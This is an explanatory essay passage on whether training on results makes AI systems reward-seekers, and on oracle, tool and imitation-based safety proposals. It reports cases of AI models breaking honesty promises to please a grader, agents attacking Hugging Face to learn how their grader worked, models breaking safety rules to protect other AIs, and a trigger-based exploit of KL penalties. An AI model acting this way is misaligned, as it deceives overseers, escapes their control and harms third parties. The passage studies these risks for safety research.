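All these restrictions are worthwhile only if training on results is as risky as Bengio thinks. One risk is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader (the program or model that scores its answers) would reward and does that. Reward hacking, by contrast, means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a well-known game-playing agent whose boat spun in circles to collect points. The agent was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a grader. A model can also seek reward while behaving perfectly, for example by deciding not to cheat because the grader would probably notice.

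That makes reward-seeking hard to detect, since a model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do the job may act identically. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training, and did the following:

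1. They made two copies of each version.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents which implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty |
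|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite.

A second experiment used harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of the model followed the grader's preferences more when these conflicted with those of users or developers, though the trend was stronger on some sets than others. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the influence of those authorities changed little during training, so reinforcement learning hadn't simply made the model easier to influence.

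This supports part of Bengio's premise, because training on results gave o3 a tendency its developers didn't want, and the tendency grew as training went on. But the experiment left out the safety training a released model would get. It also doesn't show whether approval was the model's final goal or a means to another, and a model can seek its grader's approval without seeking survival or power.

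The effect didn't appear when vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Both results could be right, since o3 presumably had much more reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit that the reward never mentions. Suppose that a model thinks about its grader in 20% of its attempts, and that those attempts succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. If each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their success, the share that involve the grader becomes

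(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 23%

After 20 rounds the share is 91%. If the model never thought about the grader at the start, the share would stay at zero. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) showed both effects in experiments on a small artificial policy. Traits that merely accompanied good actions spread, traits that accompanied bad ones died out, and a trait that no action displayed could neither spread nor die out.

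Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, develops a general way to measure these pressures. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Working out what the grader rewards helps in nearly every environment, while a trick for one coding puzzle helps only with that puzzle. In a toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can likewise dominate after training, even when it starts out very rare, if the tasks are varied enough. This is awkward for developers because varied training is also a standard way to make agents more broadly capable.

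Lu and Bengio describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity challenges and the agents found a way to calculate the correct answers without doing the work. The agents believed the grader would inspect their activity and reject those answers, so roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grader worked. The grader checked only whether the answers were correct. These agents had been trained both on text and with reinforcement learning, so the incident doesn't show which kind of training was responsible.

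### Drives copied from human text

Removing the rewards may not be enough, because learning to predict human text can also give a model human motives. Lu and Bengio point to models that break safety rules to protect other AI systems. Doing so doesn't help with the user's task and puts the model at risk, so they suggest the behaviour may come from imitating people. LawZero also cites Anthropic's finding that training on text about bad behaviour makes a model more likely to behave that way.

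The two sources can work together. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning. The model's behaviour before reinforcement learning, when it had learned only from examples, was a useful guide to which alignment-relevant behaviours would appear afterwards, but reinforcement learning could make them far more or less common. The developers predicted these changes better when they also considered how well each behaviour scored under the reward, and they could also predict when a change to the reward would suppress misbehaviour. The risk therefore depends on which behaviours a model has already learned and on what the reward favours, and a carefully chosen reward can reduce it.

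If human text is a large part of the problem, an ordinary language model without reinforcement learning would not be a safe substitute for the Predictor, and Scientist AI would depend heavily on contextualization, its least developed part. Contextualization doesn't remove human motives from what the Predictor learns, because it has to learn how manipulation works to predict what a manipulative person will write next. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and argue that the Predictor would treat such motives as facts about people without adopting them.

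They also claim that the Predictor could in principle reproduce the next-word predictions of an ordinary language model. A scaffold could therefore query the Predictor for what a skilled person would type next, and then type it. This would recover much of the competence of behavioral cloning, but the copied actions would also reflect the person's goals.

Even a scaffold that asked only factual questions would depend on how the Predictor interprets "Y is true". In many subjects the data contain few verified facts and many opinions, so the Predictor might learn to treat "Y is true" as if it meant "well-informed people would say Y". Its answers would then imitate those people. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking that its answers stay consistent when someone rephrases, translates or negates a question. A Predictor that imitated careful experts might also pass these checks, because careful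 experts are usually consistent. A harder test would use questions that most experts got wrong before a measurement settled them, and would exclude that measurement and everything written after it from the training data.

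## Oracles, tools and conditioned predictors as safety proposals

Researchers were proposing safe systems built on prediction long before Scientist AI. Four earlier proposals differ in what they need from prediction and in who acts on the result:

| Proposal | What prediction has to supply | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers to questions | The person who asked |
| Tool AI | The outcome of each possible plan | A person who reads the best plan |
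| Conditioned predictor | What a chosen kind of writer would produce | A person who uses the text |
| Constrained imitation | What a trusted person would do next | The system itself |

All four proposals face the same dilemma. A system that learns little practical skill from prediction is probably safer, but companies will prefer agents. If it learns a lot, anyone can turn it into an agent with a few lines of code.

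### Oracles and tools

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an oracle as an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They think an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Their definition limits the system's outputs but not how it is trained, so an oracle could be a pure predictor or an agent with goals.

The second kind could use its answers to achieve its goals. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists some cases from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. An oracle might steer its users towards easy questions, or change the world so that its answers are easier to get right. For example, an oracle rewarded for accurately forecasting a hospital's waiting times could earn a high reward by recommending that the hospital close.

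Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, suggested building systems without such goals. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. In his account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool explains that action to the user, while the agent carries it out. Karnofsky expected general AI to work as a tool by default, because most software already keeps the calculation separate from the action.

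Tool AI needs more than passive prediction, because somebody has to choose a quantity and a program has to search for the plan that maximises it. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of asking a tool AI for a plan to prevent human suffering. One such plan is to kill everyone, and another is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. A person would reject the first plan on reading it, but a plan for running a national power grid could have a million details, and the summary might leave out the detail that matters. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the AI is one of its owner's resources, so the most effective plan may be to let the AI act.

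Critics also objected that a tool would have to gather data, which is a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that it could report what data it needed and why. People could later stop reviewing the kinds of requests that had proved safe. That seems workable, though each review they drop makes the tool a little more like an agent.

### Asking what a careful person would write

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes asking a language model for predictions instead of plans. It treats the model as predicting what a camera would show, where the "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into training text. The model predicts what text would come next, given that the text in the prompt exists. For instance, a user could describe a researcher starting a project and ask what the researcher had produced a year later. To predict that well, the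 model would have to work out much of the research done in that year.

A conditioned predictor can be trained entirely passively, although Hubinger and colleagues also count some kinds of fine-tuning as ways to condition it. They consider conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models.

The difficulty is that users can only set conditions on what the camera shows. They can specify a human name at the top of a paper, but they can't specify that a human really wrote it. Asking for exceptionally good work also makes an AI author more likely. Suppose the model expects AIs to write 10% of the research papers in 2035, and expects any given AI paper to be 20 times as likely as a human one to be brilliant. The chance that a brilliant paper comes from an AI is then

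(0.1 × 20) / (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1) = 69%

The model would therefore mostly write what it predicts an AI would write, and that AI might be trying to mislead its readers. Hubinger and colleagues call such problems potentially fatal, and they mainly propose choosing conditions that suggest a human author. This has become harder since 2023 because some developers now include records of AI agents in pretraining data.

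### Staying close to a trusted person

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study systems that do act. Developers often train a language model to imitate people, then use reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting away from the imitator, as OpenAI did with its Minecraft policy. The usual measure of drift is

KL(agent ‖ imitator) = average of ln(agent's probability / imitator's probability)

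where the average is over the agent's own actions. If the imitator would never do something, the penalty for doing it is infinite. That sounds like a firm guarantee, but an imitator is rarely so certain. Suppose a trusted person would never delete a colleague's files, and the imitator, which has seen no similar situation, gives this a probability of 0.1%. An agent that deletes the files 0.1% of the time is at zero distance from the imitator but infinitely far from the person.

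Cohen and colleagues proved that a reward-seeking agent can exploit this uncertainty very cheaply. Their imitator is an idealised one that considers every computer program as a possible description of the person and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Take any program that has described the person well so far.
2. Add an instruction to behave this way until some new event happens, then maximise reward. Suppose this makes the program 100 bits longer.
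3. The event has never happened, so the longer program fits the recordings equally well. The imitator has to keep giving it at least 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the shorter program's weight.
4. When the event happens, the agent switches to maximising reward. Its total penalty is at most about ln(2¹⁰⁰) ≈ 69, however long it carries on.

That averages 0.00007 per action over a million actions. More recordings help very little, because they rule out some of the simple events that could serve as a trigger, but others keep turning up.

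The researchers also tested a small version of the problem. Mixtral, an open language model trained only by prediction, played a student, and an agent built on the same model played the teacher. Reinforcement learning rewarded the agent when a classifier judged the student's replies to be positive. When the agent was allowed a total penalty of up to 20 per conversation, it learned to say nothing. A silent teacher usually got a silent student, the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral (0.5 out of 1), and many empty replies fit into one conversation. Most of the penalty came from the first few silences, and staying silent after that added almost no penalty.

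Agents with a limit of 10 did the same, but less consistently. Even 10 is a fairly tight limit, since it roughly corresponds to behaviour that the original model would show once in 22,000 conversations (e¹⁰). GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the original model's teaching above that of the agents with the looser limit 89% of the time. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the systems were too weak to test the theorem directly, and that an empty reply is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

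The proposed solution is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any credible model of the person assigns it. Suppose one model of a driver gives braking 70% and steering 30%, while another gives each 50%. The imitator brakes 50% of the time, steers 30% of the time and asks for help the other 20%. If any credible model gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes it. If at least one credible model is accurate, an agent that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the person.

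Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. It also needs an expert on call, as DAgger does, so it isn't purely passive prediction. In theory, the requests for help become rare over time. The researchers expect the method to allow "decently-superhuman" performance but concede that it could limit how far a system surpasses people.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

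The other half of the dilemma fits into four lines of simplified code:

```
while not finished(record):
    action = predict_next_action(record)
    result = carry_out(action)
    record = record + action + result
```

Suppose the record starts with a description of a skilled administrator repairing a website that won't load. The predictor supplies the command such a person would probably type, the third line runs it, and the fourth adds the computer's response to the record. This is a simplified version of the ReAct design described earlier. The system as a whole now acts, even though the predictor's training may have been entirely passive and its weights don't change.

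If a programmer replaces `carry_out(action)` with a line that shows the action to a person and waits, the system is close to Karnofsky's tool again. Anyone who can edit the code can therefore make the same predictor part of a tool or an agent.

How well such an agent performs depends on what the predictor has learned. Agents trained by imitation, such as OpenCUA-32B and the Minecraft agents, ran in loops like this and had the most trouble with long tasks. The loop does turn a predictor into an agent, but the evidence so far suggests that the agent isn't reliable.

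A fifth line could change that by retraining the predictor on its successful runs. Such interactive training can bring out a great deal of unused ability, as it did for DeepSeek's base model in mathematics. A company with a very strong predictor may therefore be close to having a strong agent, even if the four-line version is weak.

*LLMs as a planning overhang* similarly argues that language models used as tools look largely harmless but will make future agents more dangerous. It says one possible conclusion is to speed up work on agents and slow down work on tools that plan. That makes sense only if dangerous agents are coming anyway and earlier ones would be easier to handle.

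### What companies lose by keeping a tool

Gwern argues that agents will be both cheaper and more intelligent than tools. If an AI takes ten minutes to draft a plan and a person takes another ten to check it, making the AI 100 times faster cuts the total from 20 minutes to just over ten. Removing the person as well cuts it to six seconds. Human checks may not even improve the result. In chess tournaments where people could use computers, the human partners helped at first, but by around 2007 they were increasingly losing games through their own errors, including misclicks.

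The argument about intelligence is that acting helps a system learn, because the system can choose which examples to study, which experiment to run and how long to think about each question. Gwern offers a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, since the agent can answer questions when acting doesn't help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. It also compares only performance, so it can't show that the extra performance is worth the extra risk.

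Many of the actions on Gwern's list are also fairly limited. A developer could let a model choose its next training example from a fixed library without letting it send emails or spend money. This would no longer be passive prediction, but the model would have far less power than one that controlled a company.

In April 2023, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* asked whether events had supported Karnofsky or his critics. Karnofsky's view looked fairly good then, since prediction had produced very general systems that mostly answered questions. Companies have since worked hard to turn the same kind of model into agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion site to a 2025 book about the dangers of AI, points out that this makes business sense because users want agents. Gwern's economic prediction has held up well, but his claim that agents are better at learning is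 harder to judge because so much of today's agents' ability still comes from prediction.

### Jobs that need no skill in acting

A predictor doesn't have to match agents at every task. It is best suited to forecasting, because it only has to output a probability and never has to recover from a wrong move. The main uncertainty is whether a model that has learned only from the past can predict a future in which conditions have changed, a problem Hubinger and colleagues also raise.

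Reviewing plans is harder, since the reviewer has to know what goes wrong when they are carried out. The VLAW experiments with robots suggest that this takes records of failure, but not necessarily the reviewer's own failures. A software reviewer also avoids much of the delay in Gwern's argument, because the agent doesn't have to wait for a person.

Whether research advice is passive depends on how people use it. Finding a gap in a proof requires no skill in acting. But an adviser that recommends an experiment, reads the result and recommends another is running the four-line loop, with laboratory staff carrying out the third line. That adviser needs to be good at exploring, and language models made most of their mistakes in *Causal Discovery Bench* when designing experiments. Lampinen and colleagues showed that a model can learn to experiment from records, but only in small worlds with excellent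 demonstrators.

### Does predicting an agent make a model one?

*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, distinguishes a language model from the characters whose words it predicts. On this view, a model can portray characters with any goals, as far as its ability allows, without having those goals itself. Hubinger and colleagues think this is basically right. They also assume that the model makes each prediction as accurate as it can, and does not distort early answers to make later ones easier.

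This distinction is reassuring while the output is only text, but the third line of the loop runs a character's commands whether or not the model shares the character's goals. A model predicting an honest administrator will probably repair the website. If something in the record makes a saboteur more likely, the same model may start deleting files.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that predicting what people write can also require more ability than people have. For example, a web page might list the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the primes. The author could simply multiply the primes, but a perfect predictor would have to factor the product. No model will be able to do this for very large primes just because such a page exists, but the example shows that training on human text does not obviously limit a model to human ability.

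### Whether imitators are safer even when they act

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that even an advanced imitator that takes actions would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had that control. A system that took over and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a person, so better imitation should make such an outcome less likely.

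Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments for the opposite view. One is that an imitator might come to predict that it is a character in a story about an AI taking over the world. They reply that human authors can describe such a takeover but can't write a plan that would work, so an imitation of their writing wouldn't contain one either. Another argument is that a hidden agent inside the network might behave well during training and pursue its own goals later. They think the agent's only useful job during training would be to pass on predictions from another part of the network, so training would tend to replace it with something simpler, although they admit that this argument isn't conclusive.

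Their case is fairly persuasive for a system that copies ordinary people one action at a time. It is less persuasive for smaller harms, since people do commit fraud and sabotage. The historical record may also be a poor guide to what a million fast imitators would do together, because no person has ever worked as a million fast copies. The reply about stories depends on humans having written the training data, which is less true now that the data include the work of capable AI agents.

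Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks imitation explains much of the good behaviour of current language models. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he points out that pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. A model that learns people usually write "thank you" at a certain point will write it there itself, whereas a person with no social instincts could observe the same thing and feel no urge to say it. Most people who seem kind in text aren't planning a betrayal, so a model that copies them probably isn't either.

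Byrnes illustrates how much of a model's skill comes from imitation by guessing its chance of producing a difficult proof. He puts it at 10⁻⁵⁰ with random weights, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI approval, and 30% after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. He credits imitation with about 99% of the skill, though by his figures pretraining accounts for 47 of the 49.5 powers of ten of improvement, or 95%. The later training still makes the proof 300 times more likely, which is the difference a user would notice.

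Byrnes then divides a model's behaviour into three kinds: good behaviour that stays good, good behaviour that would turn into betrayal given the chance, and behaviour that is rude or incoherent. Training on approval removes most of the third kind but can't separate the first two. Training on results favours whatever works, which sometimes includes lying and cheating, so he expects betrayal to become more common. His account is a sketch based on argument and users' reports, and he doesn't measure how common each kind is. But it fits the o3 experiment in the previous section, where the model broke promises more often during training in order to please the grader.

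If Byrnes is right, an agent made by running an imitator in a loop could be safer than an equally skilled agent trained on outcomes, but he doubts that it could stay competitive. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that imitators can't get far beyond the human record, and that any system that can go further must choose its actions by their consequences. He expects such a system to be ruthless by default.

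Byrnes asks readers to picture millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a similar position invented science and industry. The models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and if they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would build up. He thinks they would have to test whether each idea works, and that over the centuries this test would replace the influence of human text.

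A commenter replied that people also judge ideas by results without being ruthless, because they have social instincts, so a good enough imitator might copy both. The commenter also wondered whether competent adults who forgot everything after an hour could still invent things by taking obsessive notes. If so, a frozen model with a good filing system might too. Byrnes answered that a model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the process of learning it. He adds in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that if developers built a system that kept retraining itself, its ability to learn would come from the retraining code, not from imitation.
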